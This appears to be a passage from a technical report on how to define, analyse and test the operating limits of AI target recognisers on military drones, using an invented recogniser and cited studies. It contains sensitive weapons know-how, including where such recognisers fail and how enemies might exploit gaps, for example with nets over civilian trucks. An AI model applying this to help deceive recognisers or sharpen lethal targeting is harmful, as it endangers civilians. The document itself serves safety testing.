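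Christensen and colleagues divide a domain into a taxonomy and an ontology. The taxonomy lists parameters, such as altitude or speed, and their permitted ranges. The ontology records how the parameters depend on one another. For example, a car's smallest turning circle grows with its speed, so some combinations of speed and steering are impossible even though each value is within its range. Experts can often state the ranges, but the dependencies are much harder to write down in advance, particularly when they involve the weather.

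### What a military domain has to add

If an automated car's domain excludes snow, its owner can leave it parked when it snows. An army cannot count on avoiding excluded conditions, because the enemy can create them after a drone has taken off. For example, if the invented recogniser's domain excluded camouflage nets, an enemy who learned of the exclusion would start using nets.

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) distinguishes military from civilian domains mainly by how much they change. In commercial aviation, the domain is largely static because regulations fix flight paths and procedures, and changes come with long notice. In war, opponents use concealment and deception to mislead each other's systems. The agency concludes that military systems must be able to adapt their domain.

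Adapting a system to new conditions means updating both its declared domain and its software. A developer can add camouflage nets to the declared domain in a minute, but the recogniser will be no better at finding tanks under nets until someone has collected images, retrained it and tested it again. A military domain therefore needs a date and a version number, so that a unit can tell whether its copy of the software came before or after nets were added to the domain.

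The same white paper also contains a more relaxed passage on deception, which calls tanks painted pink "a very remote concern" while autonomous vehicles still struggle to cross natural terrain without GPS. That is a fair way to set priorities for research on ground vehicles, but it is less convincing for target recognition, where an enemy can already use ordinary nets and branches.

The description must also include jamming, but where it belongs depends on the sensor. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists electronic jamming among the disturbances that a radar recogniser should withstand, since it can corrupt the radar image itself. Jamming of satellite navigation does not affect the image from a daylight camera, but it can make the drone's position and altitude estimates unreliable, and the drone may then be unable to determine whether it is inside its domain.

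Accurate recognition alone does not protect civilians, as the Zaporizhzhia strike showed. "No civilians within 200 metres of the target" is a sensible condition for an attack, but a recogniser trained only on vehicles cannot check it, so the domain should specify who must check it instead.

Vehicles that look alike need their own entry, including those the recogniser is supposed to ignore. Shaya's work on incomplete image libraries suggests why. In one comparison, the test angle was 45° away from the training images. When no vehicle type had training images from the test angle, accuracy was 22.4%. When most types had them, accuracy for the few that did not fell to 9.0%, and the network mislabelled most of their images as a type that did. If the same happened in a weapon, adding pictures of enemy trucks could make it more likely to mistake a poorly documented civilian truck for one of them.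 A domain that lists "trucks" in one line and "all angles" in another would hide this risk.

### Mission, platform and model input

A domain can describe the mission, the platform that carries the sensor, or the input that reaches the model. Planners think in terms of the mission, such as patrolling a road between two villages on summer mornings. The invented developer's altitude limits of 100 to 400 metres describe the platform. The recogniser receives only pixels, so the useful limits for its input are how many pixels a vehicle covers, how blurred they are and how much the vehicle stands out from the ground.

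These boundaries do not coincide. Suppose that a truck 200 metres from the invented drone's camera is 60 pixels long in the image, and that this length is inversely proportional to distance. When the drone is 400 metres up and its camera points straight down, the truck is 400 metres away and 30 pixels long. If the camera points only 30° below the horizontal, the distance is the altitude divided by the sine of the angle, or 400 / 0.5 = 800 metres, and the truck is 15 pixels long. Both flights are within the altitude limit. A flight at 450 metres with the camera pointing straight down exceeds the limit, but the truck is still about 27 pixels long, nearly twice as long as in the permitted flight with the angled camera.

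If the recogniser needs 30 pixels, the correct platform limit is a distance of 400 metres. The maximum altitude is then 400 metres when the camera looks straight down and 200 metres when it looks down at 30°. A single altitude limit would be too strict for the first view or too loose for the second.

The mission description is even further from the pixels. "Summer mornings" includes dew on the asphalt and a low sun, which the planner may never have thought of as conditions. Someone has to translate each level of description into the others, but the person who writes the mission plan will rarely know about the pixels.

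### A limit drawn on a map

In a Swedish demonstration in January 2026, people set a drone's limits at mission level by defining the mission and its parameters, then pressed a button to start it. The small drone flew over a snow-covered test range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. A pilot stood by but did not intervene. The drone belonged to a BAE Systems Bofors programme and used software from Scaleout Systems. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320.

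According to TechRadar's headline, the drone relied on a "human-drawn map". The article does not describe the map, and Scaleout's own accounts do not mention one, so its size and exact function are unclear. It presumably marked an area within which the drone could search or attack.

An area of this kind is attractive as a limit because a commander can draw it without knowing how the recogniser works. If reconnaissance has found no civilians in a valley, the commander can confine the drone to it for the next ten minutes. But this restricts only where the drone operates, so fog or a civilian car can still enter the valley.

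*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), an engineering account by the developer Scaleout, describes a Swedish strike demonstration that Tom's Hardware treats as a separate event. It gives conditions that a map would not show: −18 °C, snow, a range of 5 km and three kinds of target (a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle). Scaleout writes that heavy fog "challenged our object detection models", but it publishes no detection rates with and without fog. It also acknowledges that a fixed model reflects the conditions it was trained in and will do worse with camouflage or new types of target.

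A limit that a person draws on a map can still depend on the learned recogniser it is meant to restrict. Scaleout's drone has no sensor that measures distance, so it estimates how far away a target is from the target's size in the image and the known size of that type of vehicle. If the software gets the type wrong, it also gets the distance wrong. For example, a vehicle 3 metres wide might be 480 metres away, outside a permitted area that ends at 450 metres. If the software mistakes it for a type that is 2.5 metres wide, it will place it at 480 × 2.5 / 3 = 400 metres, inside the permitted area. Scaleout reports that averaging over many frames brought its position estimates to within one or two metres of the true position, but averaging would not correct this error if the software made the same mistake in every frame.

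### Expert lists and recorded data

The traditional way to describe a domain is to ask experts, early in development, for a list of parameters and ranges. This works well when they understand the system and its surroundings, but a range includes everything between its ends. In one of Shaya's experiments, the recogniser's training images came from depression angles of 15° and 60°. A developer could easily have described it as suitable for "15° to 60°", but its accuracy was about 73% at the two training angles and only 58% at 30° and 57% at 45°.

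Combining ranges causes the same problem. If a hypothetical drone has flown only high in clear air and low in haze, a list of its altitude and visibility ranges will also include high flights in haze, which nobody has tried.

Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, propose to derive the domain from recorded data instead. Each record is a point whose coordinates are the conditions at that moment, such as altitude and visibility. The method gives every point a score that equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new set of conditions *x*, it combines the scores α₁, α₂ and so on from all the points:

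α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × …

If α(*x*) reaches a threshold, *x* is inside the domain.

Suppose that the invented drone has records for a single parameter, at 200 and 260 metres, and that each point's score is exp(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the distance from the point in units of 30 metres. A flight at 230 metres is one unit from both points. Each point gives a score of 0.61, and the combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.61)², or about 0.85. A flight at 320 metres is two units from one point and four from the other, and its combined score is about 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the domain includes 230 metres and excludes 320.

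In the full method, the developers first decide what share of suitable conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, then use records they held back to set the threshold accordingly. If they also have records of conditions known to be unsuitable, the method shrinks the regions around nearby points until every unsuitable record has a low score. The resulting domain can have gaps and curved edges, which a list of ranges cannot express. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and one aviation case.

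The published method still needs experts to decide which conditions to record and which records belong inside the domain. If nobody recorded whether the road was wet, wetness cannot be a dimension of the domain. The method also assumes that conditions are continuous quantities, such as altitude, but vehicle type and camouflage are categories.

A derived domain also reflects the choices of whoever collected the data. The *ATRNet-STAR* team made most of its flights between eight in the evening and two in the morning, in light wind and without rain. A domain derived from those records would exclude rain, although radar is useful partly because it works in rain. The data alone cannot show whether a condition is missing because the system fails in it or because the crew did not fly in it.

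For a weapon, it makes sense to use both methods and look at where they disagree. If the experts' list includes haze at 350 metres and no record comes close to that condition, either the list is too broad or the system needs to be flown in haze. Developers should also check whether the training images cover the domain before they pay for test flights.

### The invented recogniser's 972 combinations

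The invented developer's first declaration is too vague to test because it uses phrases like "by day" and "over farmland and roads". The developer rewrites it as six factors, each with a few possible values.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Vehicle type | Tank, armoured personnel carrier, military truck, civilian truck |
| Background | Dry road, wet road, farmland |
| Light | High sun, low sun, overcast |
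| Range from camera to vehicle | 200 m, 300 m, 400 m |
| Viewing angle below the horizontal | 30°, 60°, 90° |
| Concealment | None, partly under trees, camouflage net |

One factor with four values and five factors with three values each give 4 × 3⁵ = 972 combinations. The recogniser and all the numbers are invented.

The table uses range and viewing angle instead of altitude because they are closer to what the recogniser receives. Altitude is the range multiplied by the sine of the angle, so the lowest is 200 × sin 30° = 100 metres and the highest is 400 × sin 90° = 400 metres, which keeps the table within the altitudes first declared. Two of the nine pairs of range and angle, 400 metres at 60° and 400 metres at 90°, put the drone above 300 metres, where the earlier test flights fell short of the army's requirement. Those two pairs account for 216 of the 972 combinations.

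In the 243 combinations with a civilian truck, the correct response is to draw no box. The army's requirement to cue 90% of vehicles applies only to military vehicles. The army needs a second requirement that limits how often the recogniser may cue a civilian truck by mistake, because a recogniser that put a box around everything would meet the first requirement.

The table omits many factors, including haze, paint, dust, damage and vehicles parked close together. Adding just one more factor with three values would triple the number of combinations to 2,916, so the developer cannot include them all. Each omitted factor still needs a line stating the intended condition, such as "clear air" or "one vehicle in view". Otherwise a reader may assume that the recogniser can cope with any value of that factor.

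Even the factors in the table have coarsely spaced values. The table includes wet road and low sun, which together cause the recogniser's known failure at an altitude of about 220 metres. But the nearest altitudes that the table's ranges and angles produce are 200 and 260 metres, so a team that flew only the listed combinations could miss the failure.

### How often each condition occurs

A list of conditions gives equal weight to every combination, whether a patrol will meet it daily or never. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that such a list is not enough for learned components, because people judge them by their average performance, which depends on the mix of test cases.

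He illustrates this with software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will report 86%. At Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers worked correctly on the same software, but if the contract had promised 90% accuracy, they would have disagreed about whether the software met it.

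Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the domain. He asks experts to estimate how often each value occurs, such as how often a road is wet, and to provide a simple function that describes how one factor influences another. Algorithms then calculate the probabilities of the combinations, because experts could not realistically estimate all 972 individually. His worked example is a system that detects obstacles for automated trains.

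Whether a system passes can depend on how one factor influences another. Suppose that the invented drone always flies over roads at about 220 metres, that the road is wet on 20% of its passes and that the sun is low on 25%. In the earlier test, the recogniser cued 40% of vehicles when both were true and about 96% otherwise. If wetness and low sun are independent, they coincide on 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of passes, and the drone cues about 93% of vehicles overall, which meets the 90% requirement. But if the roads are wet only from morning dew, they may be wet only when the sun is low. The two would then coincide on 20% of passes, and the drone would cue about 85% of vehicles, failing the requirement even though wet roads and low sun are each as common as before.

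Probabilities for a train line can come from timetables and weather records, but those for a battlefield are partly guesses. Sparrow and colleagues objected to random sampling for this reason. The enemy can also change the probabilities. If half of the vehicles on a road have nets over them this week and none did last week, the old average no longer describes what the patrol will meet. An enemy may throw nets over abandoned farm trucks to serve as decoys, and an expert would probably have put the chance of that combination close to zero.

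An army can partly protect itself by recording the detection rate for each condition separately from its forecast of how likely each condition is. When patrols report more nets, a planner can update the forecast and recalculate the expected detection rate in minutes, without another test flight. This works only for conditions in which the drone has flown often enough to give a usable rate. If 1,200 passes were spread evenly over 972 combinations of conditions, most combinations would get only one pass.

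## Finding likely weak points before testing: training data and hazard analysis

The hypothetical test team cannot fly all 972 combinations of conditions often enough to measure each one, so it has to choose which to test most. Two kinds of analysis can guide that choice before flight testing begins. Developers can compare the training images with the declared domain and list the conditions missing from the images. Engineers can also start from the harm they want to prevent and work out how the drone, its software and its operator could together cause it.

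### Counting pairs of conditions

Each of the invented recogniser's 40,000 training images has six labels, one for each factor in its table of conditions: vehicle type, background, light, range, viewing angle and concealment. Six labels form 15 pairs. An image of a tank on a dry road under a high sun, for example, contains the pairs "tank, dry road" and "dry road, high sun", among others. Combinatorial coverage is the share of all possible pairs that appear at least once in the data. Developers can also count triples or larger groups:

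coverage = combinations of that size in the data / possible combinations of that size

Vehicle type has four values and the other five factors have three each. Vehicle type therefore forms 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of values with each of the other factors, or 60 in total. The other five factors form ten combinations of two, each giving 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, or 90 in total. The developer finds 132 of the 150 possible pairs in the images, so coverage is 88%.

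The 18 missing pairs are more useful than the percentage. Sixteen of them involve a wet road, because the camera crews filmed only dry roads. The other two are a camouflage net seen from directly above and a civilian truck under a camouflage net. A dataset can therefore cover 88% of the pairs and still contain no images of one of the three backgrounds. The developer puts all 18 pairs on a list of suspected limits, then collects images of them, asks the testers to include them in test flights, or removes them from the declared domain.

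If the developer had made this list before the 1,200 test flights, it would have included wet roads under a low sun, where the recogniser missed most vehicles. It would also have included wet roads under a high sun and under cloud, where the flights revealed no problem, so a pair of conditions missing from the training data is a reason to test for a weakness but does not prove there is one.

The truck under a net is a different kind of risk. If every net in the training images covers a military vehicle, the recogniser can learn that a net means a military vehicle. In a talk, *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) give the example of a classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves that had learned to detect snow instead, because its training data lacked combinations such as huskies in snow. An enemy could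 exploit the same kind of gap by throwing nets over farm trucks.

The method comes from software testing, where interactions among two to four components account for most faults (Cody and Freeman, 2023, *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*). Checking only pairs is a compromise, because larger groups expose more gaps but produce a longer list than anyone can test. The invented recogniser, for example, has 630 possible triples, and with 18 pairs missing, its images can contain at most 506 of them, or 80%.

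### Whether gaps predict errors

Researchers at Virginia Tech and NIST, the US standards institute, have tested whether such gaps predict errors. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, by Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, extends the count to two datasets, so that a developer can calculate what share of the pairs in one is missing from the other.

They applied it to images of aircraft in California. A model trained on images from the south of the state did worse in the north, but a model trained in the north did not do worse in the south, according to Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*. The southern images contained 88% of the pairs found in the northern ones, and the northern images contained 98% of the pairs found in the southern ones. The southern dataset was larger, with about 22,000 images to the north's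 10,000, according to Cody (2020), in *Certification in Operational Environments*. The number of images was therefore a poor guide to where the model would work. But this is one comparison between two regions, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of predicting which model would do worse in the other region.

In the 2022 paper *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues report a more detailed experiment on handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on 10,000 digits at each of several rotation angles. Each image had four labels: the digit, whether its shape contained a closed loop, how much ink it had, and which of 25 regions it fell into when a second network arranged the images by similarity. They called an image "covered" if every pair of its labels occurred in the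 training data.

| Rotation | Share of images with a missing pair | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on images with a missing pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 2% | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 17% | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 32% | 21% | 9% |

The network did much worse at every angle on images with a missing pair, so the method correctly identified harder images. But accuracy on covered images also fell, from 96% to 21%. A developer who took full coverage as a sign of safety would have approved a network that misread about four out of five covered digits.

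Cody and Freeman later looked at six small public datasets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They trained three kinds of classifier and compared the cases each got right with those it got wrong. In nearly every instance, the two groups lacked different numbers of the combinations found in the training data. Group size alone may explain much of this difference, because a good classifier makes few mistakes, and a small group of cases will lack more combinations than a large one whatever caused the mistakes. The one classifier whose groups barely differed was right 48% of the time, so its groups were about the same size.

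### Factors that nobody labelled

The digits experiment also shows why a model can misclassify covered images. Rotation caused the errors, but it was not one of the four labels. Turning a digit hardly changes its loops or ink, and of the four labels, only the similarity region changed with rotation. When Cody and colleagues left that label out, coverage no longer correlated with error.

The developer in the invented example has the same problem with haze. If nobody labelled haze, the recogniser's training data could have 100% coverage without a single hazy image. It would also be hard for a program to add the label afterwards, because someone has to know first that haze matters.

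Developers can check whether the factors they have labelled affect a model's performance. For each combination of values, they train a new model from scratch on a dataset of the usual size that leaves out that combination, then see whether the model does worse on images that have it. Lanus and Freeman describe such an experiment on satellite images of aircraft. Image resolution, hour of day and biome (the type of natural landscape) affected both precision (the share of the model's detections that were really aircraft) and recall (the share of the aircraft that it found). Season affected only recall. The satellite's viewing angle, measured from the vertical, had no detectable effect on either.

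That last result is surprising given Shaya's radar experiments, in which a change of viewing angle alone removed much of the accuracy. The two studies used different sensors, targets and ranges of angle, so a list of important factors from one recogniser may be wrong for another. The evidence for season is also weak. Its p-value for recall, the probability of an effect at least that large if season made no difference, was 0.038 in the figures from the 2024 talk. With five factors and two measures, one p-value that low could easily occur by chance. Repeating the experiment for each of the invented recogniser's 150 pairs would take 150 training runs.

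Coverage also counts a combination the same way whether the training data contains one image of it or a thousand. That works for testing conventional software, where a bug usually shows up the first time a tester enters the combination that triggers it. But a model learns from repetition, and Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a single example may not influence it at all. In their pilot study on one public dataset, uneven numbers of examples sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding data did not always help.

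Civil aviation regulators ask for both properties. The European agency EASA wants training data to be complete, which coverage measures, and representative, which means that each condition appears about as often as in real use. According to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, its guidance does not specify how to quantify either. They propose measuring representativeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the expected share *P* of each value with its share *Q* in the data:

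*D* = sum over all values of *P* × ln(*P*/*Q*)

*D* is zero when the shares match. Suppose the invented drone will patrol roads that are wet 20% of the time, and the developer adds images until 2% show a wet road. Then *D* = 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.02) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.98) ≈ 0.298. Stefani and colleagues would rate this "moderate" and recommend collecting more. If 10% of the images show a wet road, *D* falls to 0.04, which they rate "excellent". They offer these ratings as engineering guidance, and no regulator has set them as limits.

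Their measure checks one factor at a time. If the crew filmed all its wet roads at midday after rain, the data could score "excellent" but contain no wet road under a low sun. The developer needs the count of pairs to find this gap. A pair that appears in only three images can pass both checks, so the developer should also record how many images contain each pair.

Filling a gap takes more than adding the missing combinations. When Cody and colleagues retrained their network only on rotated digits containing the missing pairs, it did not improve. Mixing these images into a random sample made training less effective, but sampling more broadly from the regions around them helped. The invented developer should probably film all kinds of vehicles on wet roads in all kinds of light, including easy scenes, rather than just the 18 pairs.

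### Why military data are thin

A military developer may be unable to commission the training images it needs, because some targets are rare and their owners keep them under cover. An army can film its own trucks in the rain, but it cannot arrange the same for enemy vehicles. Because of secrecy, an agency that holds good images of a launcher may also be unable to release them to the contractor who trains the model, or even to tell the contractor which conditions they show.

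Labels are also scarce, because someone has to establish what each picture shows, and a shape under a net in an aerial image may be a tank or a wooden decoy. Old pictures can mislead too. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) lists faulty, old or meaningless training data among the risks for software that helps crews defend against aircraft and missiles.

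Suppose the enemy introduces a new armoured carrier and the developer in this example gets 60 drone images of a captured one. Engineers filmed it in one afternoon, on dry asphalt under a high sun, from one range and one angle, with nothing covering it. The carrier can be paired with 15 values of the other five factors, and the 60 images cover only five of those pairs. Any image used for training also can't be used for testing, which needs separate data.

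Synthetic data, here computer-generated images, can fill the other ten pairs in a day. An artist builds a three-dimensional model of the carrier, and a program renders it on wet roads, under trees and from every angle. The program can also vary the scenes at random, which engineers call domain randomisation. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends automatically randomising lighting, weather, terrain and sensor noise for testing as well as training, because this produces far more scenes than people could write by hand. It warns that an expert must set realistic ranges and that the randomisation can introduce biases.

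The coverage count is now 15 out of 15 pairs, but the developer still doesn't know whether the rendered asphalt reflects a low sun the way real asphalt does. The artist may have guessed the shape of the carrier's far side, or left out the branches and spare wheels that crews tie to their vehicles. If all the carrier images are synthetic and all the truck images are real, the recogniser may learn to tell renderings from photographs instead of carriers from trucks. A developer should therefore report coverage from real images separately and keep the ten rendered pairs on the list of suspected limits until a test with a real vehicle rules them out.

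Public evidence on how well this works for rare military targets is sparse. The closest example is IQT Labs' *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 2*, which examines whether techniques for adapting a model from synthetic to real satellite images help it find aircraft types with few real examples.

### Working backwards from a loss

Even a perfect set of training images would not show how the operator uses the boxes on the screen. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, covers the whole system, including the people. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can occur even when every component works as designed.

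The analysts begin by listing losses, the outcomes that the army wants to prevent. For the hypothetical drone, these include the deaths of civilians and of friendly troops attacked by an undetected tank. The analysts then identify hazards, the conditions that can lead to a loss, such as an operator designating a civilian truck as a target. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes how analysts turn each hazard into a constraint. Here, the constraint is that the operator must not designate a vehicle before examining a magnified image of it.

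Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what and which information comes back. The commander assigns a road to the operator, who steers the drone and designates targets. The drone sends back video, its altitude and the recogniser's boxes, and the operator reports to the commander.

The analysts then ask how each control action could be unsafe. STPA has four categories for this, and the operator's action of designating a target gives an example of each.

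| How the action can be unsafe | Example for the invented drone |
|---|---|
| The operator does not take it | A tank approaches friendly troops and the operator does not designate it |
| The operator takes it | The operator designates a civilian truck |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator designates a vehicle before examining the magnified image |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The operator leaves a truck designated after it has entered a crowded village |

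Finally, the analysts look for causal scenarios, the reasons each unsafe action might happen. An operator might skip the magnified image because the last 50 boxes were correct, because a commander is demanding a quick answer, or because the box appeared too late.

### A correct cue that comes too late

Studying the training images would not reveal the limit caused by the box appearing late. Suppose a truck is visible for 12 seconds before it disappears under trees, and the operator needs eight seconds to check it carefully. To prevent flickering, the hypothetical software draws a box only after recognising the truck in 20 images. The video link adds a one-second delay.

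At its normal speed of 20 images a second, the recogniser needs one second and the box appears after two seconds. This leaves the operator ten seconds for a check that takes eight. When the drone's computer overheats and slows to four images a second, the recogniser needs five seconds and the box appears after six. The operator then has only six seconds, and must either let the truck go or designate it without completing the check.

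The truck could be on a dry road in perfect light, with thousands of similar pictures in the training data, and the recogniser could be right in all 20 images. A test that recorded only whether the box appeared would count the pass as a success, even if the box appeared too late. If a vehicle may be visible for only 12 seconds, the box must appear within four seconds to leave eight. The link uses one of those four, so the recogniser has three seconds for 20 images and the drone must process at least seven images a second.

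The same scenario can occur when the computer is cool. An operator watching four drones may notice the box five seconds after it appears, which leaves only five seconds for the check. That limit belongs in the concept of employment because faster software could recover at most one of the missing seconds.

STPA would be unlikely to find the recogniser's failure on wet asphalt under a low sun. An analyst can write "the recogniser misses the truck" as a scenario, but the control diagram doesn't show on which road or in which light this would happen. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) propose an extended version, DeepSTPA, that adds the model's development to the diagram. For the invented recogniser, this diagram would include the camera crews, and an analyst might notice that nobody had told them to film in the rain.

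### Two teams, two lists

The best public military evidence for STPA comes from a flight-test programme for an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. According to the Department of Defense, experts applied the method after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flights. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. The rules for handing control between human and software were ambiguous in some cases, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might not have been safe.

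The mandatory reviews had clearly missed many problems. It is less clear how much STPA itself helped to find them, because experts who spent the same extra time with another method might also have found dozens. Qi and colleagues write that, without a systematic review of work on learned components, it was unclear how well the extended versions of STPA worked or would transfer to other systems.

The Department of Defense warns that the quality of the analysis can vary widely with the analysts' experience of the method and with whether people who know the system take part. A team without a drone operator might not ask how long a check takes, and would then miss the late box. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* describes STPA as labour-intensive and states that engineers mainly use it where lives are at stake.

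STPA also produces no probabilities. *RL-STPA* (2026), an adaptation for reinforcement learning, describes it as a worst-case method, so a late box gets the same kind of entry whether it occurs on one patrol in ten or one in ten thousand. Someone has to estimate the frequency separately. For the invented drone, an engineer can start by running its computer in a heated chamber and recording the temperature at which it processes fewer than seven images a second.

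## Testing for the boundary

The invented test team counted missing pairs and worked backwards from losses to list conditions to check, such as wet roads, camouflage nets seen from above and a computer that slows down in the heat. The team still has to measure where performance becomes unacceptable, which for the invented recogniser means cueing fewer than 90% of military vehicles. Flights cost money and use range time, so much of a tester's skill lies in choosing which conditions to fly in.

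### Designed experiments

In a designed experiment, testers try a few values of each factor, fit a formula to the results, and use it to predict performance at values they did not test.

In the invented team's earlier test flights, the recogniser cued only 40% of vehicles at 220 metres over wet roads under a low sun. Suppose the team flies 100 passes at 150 metres and 100 at 290 metres in the same conditions, and the recogniser cues 94 vehicles at each altitude. A straight line between the two results predicts 94% at 220 metres. The usual statistical formula gives a margin of about three points, so the team would expect a true figure between 91% and 97%.

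The margin is misleading because it is calculated from the scatter among passes at 150 and 290 metres, so it accounts for chance variation at those two altitudes but not for anything unusual between them. If the team flew 5,000 passes at each altitude, the margin would shrink to half a point and the prediction would be just as wrong. This is how designed experiments can lead testers to overestimate the predictability of learned components, a problem the Department of Defense warns about.

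The Department still considers standard designs potentially useful for measuring average performance, but expects testers to have to place test points more densely, and over a wider area, than those designs would. Testing at a third altitude, 220 metres, would have exposed the hole, but the team would have needed a reason to choose it. Testing every 10 metres from 100 to 400 requires 31 altitudes, and adding a second factor with 31 values raises the number of combinations to 961.

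### Letting each result choose the next test

In an adaptive search, the results of earlier tests determine the next test point. Suppose the invented team has a simulator and wants to know how high the sun must be for the recogniser to work over a wet road from 220 metres. Each test is a batch of 100 simulated passes, and a batch succeeds if the recogniser cues at least 90 vehicles.

The team starts with two batches at very different sun heights. The batch with the sun 10° above the horizon fails, and the one at 50° succeeds. It then fits a surrogate model, a quick statistical estimate of the chance that a batch would succeed at any sun height. A common choice is Gaussian process regression, which is based on the assumption that similar conditions give similar results. Its estimates become less certain further from the conditions already tested.

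The team runs the next batch of tests where the outcome is least certain. If *p* is the estimated chance of success, *p*(1 − *p*) measures the uncertainty, which is greatest when *p* is 0.5. Suppose the surrogate model estimates *p* as 0.1 at 15°, 0.5 at 30° and 0.9 at 45°. The team tests 30°, because *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 there and 0.09 at the other two angles. The recogniser cues 97 of 100 vehicles, so the batch succeeds.

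The team adds this result, fits the surrogate again and repeats the process. A batch at 20° fails and one at 25° succeeds, so after five batches the team has located a boundary between 20° and 25°. Testing every 5° from 10° to 50° would have taken nine batches. With one factor, the method saves only four batches, but a grid of four factors with nine values each has 6,561 points, most of them probably far from a boundary.

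If the team only narrowed the interval around a known boundary, it would never test 40° and could miss another hole there. A good search therefore also includes some tests far from all earlier ones. A hole one degree wide between two successful batches will still go unfound unless a test happens to fall inside it, because the surrogate also assumes that performance is fairly smooth. Adaptive search relies on this assumption less than a designed experiment does.

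The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems lists three tools for finding boundaries: the Range Adversarial Planning Tool; BEAST (Boundary Exploration through Adaptive Sampling Techniques), which works with the statistics package JMP; and MARGInS (Model-based Analysis of Realizable Goals in Systems). The guidebook's entry on them says that such tools look for conditions in which a model's output changes rapidly, but it gives no results for any of the three.

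*An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) compared several ways of choosing simulated encounters between an automated car and another vehicle. A reference set of 10,000 or 20,000 random cases, depending on how the other vehicle behaved, showed failures in three separate regions. A search guided by Gaussian process regression found all three with 4% as many cases, as did subset simulation, which works towards rare failures in stages. Uniform random sampling found one region and very few failures. Simulated annealing, which tends towards the worst result it can find, also found only one region, because it concentrated many of its cases around a single low point.

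Simulated annealing also uses earlier results, so learning from them is not enough if the search keeps returning to the same failure. The researchers could count the regions the search missed because they had already made the full map. A team testing a new weapon has no such map and will stop searching without knowing whether it has missed a region.

A search may produce impossible conditions. *ANTI-CARLA* (2022), a framework for testing automated cars in the CARLA driving simulator, constrains its searches so that they generate meaningful cases. Without constraints, a search for failures of the invented drone might return one on a road covered in morning dew at noon in August.

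Chance can also make a boundary hard to locate. In *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), researchers recorded the limits of a driving model as pairs of situations. In one, the simulated car stayed in its lane for at least 12.5 seconds, and in the other it did not. They then repeated each pair 10 times and counted how often both outcomes recurred. The invented team could repeat its batches at 20° and 25° in the same way. If the 25° batch succeeded only six times in 10, the team would do better to set the limit at a higher sun angle.

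### Worst cases and random scenes

A worst-case search looks for the lowest score it can find, regardless of the 90% line. This is useful because ordinary data contain few dangerous situations. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) makes this point about recorded driving and describes a platform that tests automated cars using both virtual and physical elements. On that platform, the surrounding vehicles adapt their behaviour to the car under test to expose its weaknesses. For the invented drone, a simulated enemy might move trucks into shade and drape nets over them until the recogniser missed as many as possible.

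A failure found this way shows that the weakness exists, at least in the simulator, but not how often it will cause failures in use. If 300 of 2,000 searched cases fail, 15% is not an estimate of the failure rate in use, because the search was designed to favour cases likely to fail. If a search finds no failures, the system may be sound, or the search may have been too short or varied the wrong factors.

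Domain randomisation, the random variation of scenes, can give a fair estimate of average performance across the ranges that the testers chose, but it easily misses small sets of conditions in which the system fails. If such a set makes up one scene in a thousand, 1,000 random scenes will miss it with a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Random scenes also vary only in the ways that the simulator allows. If its roads are always dry, no number of scenes will show how the system performs on wet ones.

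### What a proof can cover

Formal verification proves mathematically how a system will behave for every input in a defined set, instead of testing a sample. Suppose a simple model calculates a score of 0.5 + 0.8*a* − 0.6*b* from two brightness values, and the software draws a box if the score is at least 0.5. If *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, the lowest possible score is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.64, so the software will draw a box for every input in those ranges. Trials alone could not establish this, because the ranges contain infinitely many inputs.

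A real network chains together thousands of such sums with a bend after each, so the calculations soon become very large. The Department of Defense cites a tool, Neurify, that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons (small computing units). Tools have improved since that 2018 result, but large vision models remain difficult to verify. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and small rounding errors can accumulate.

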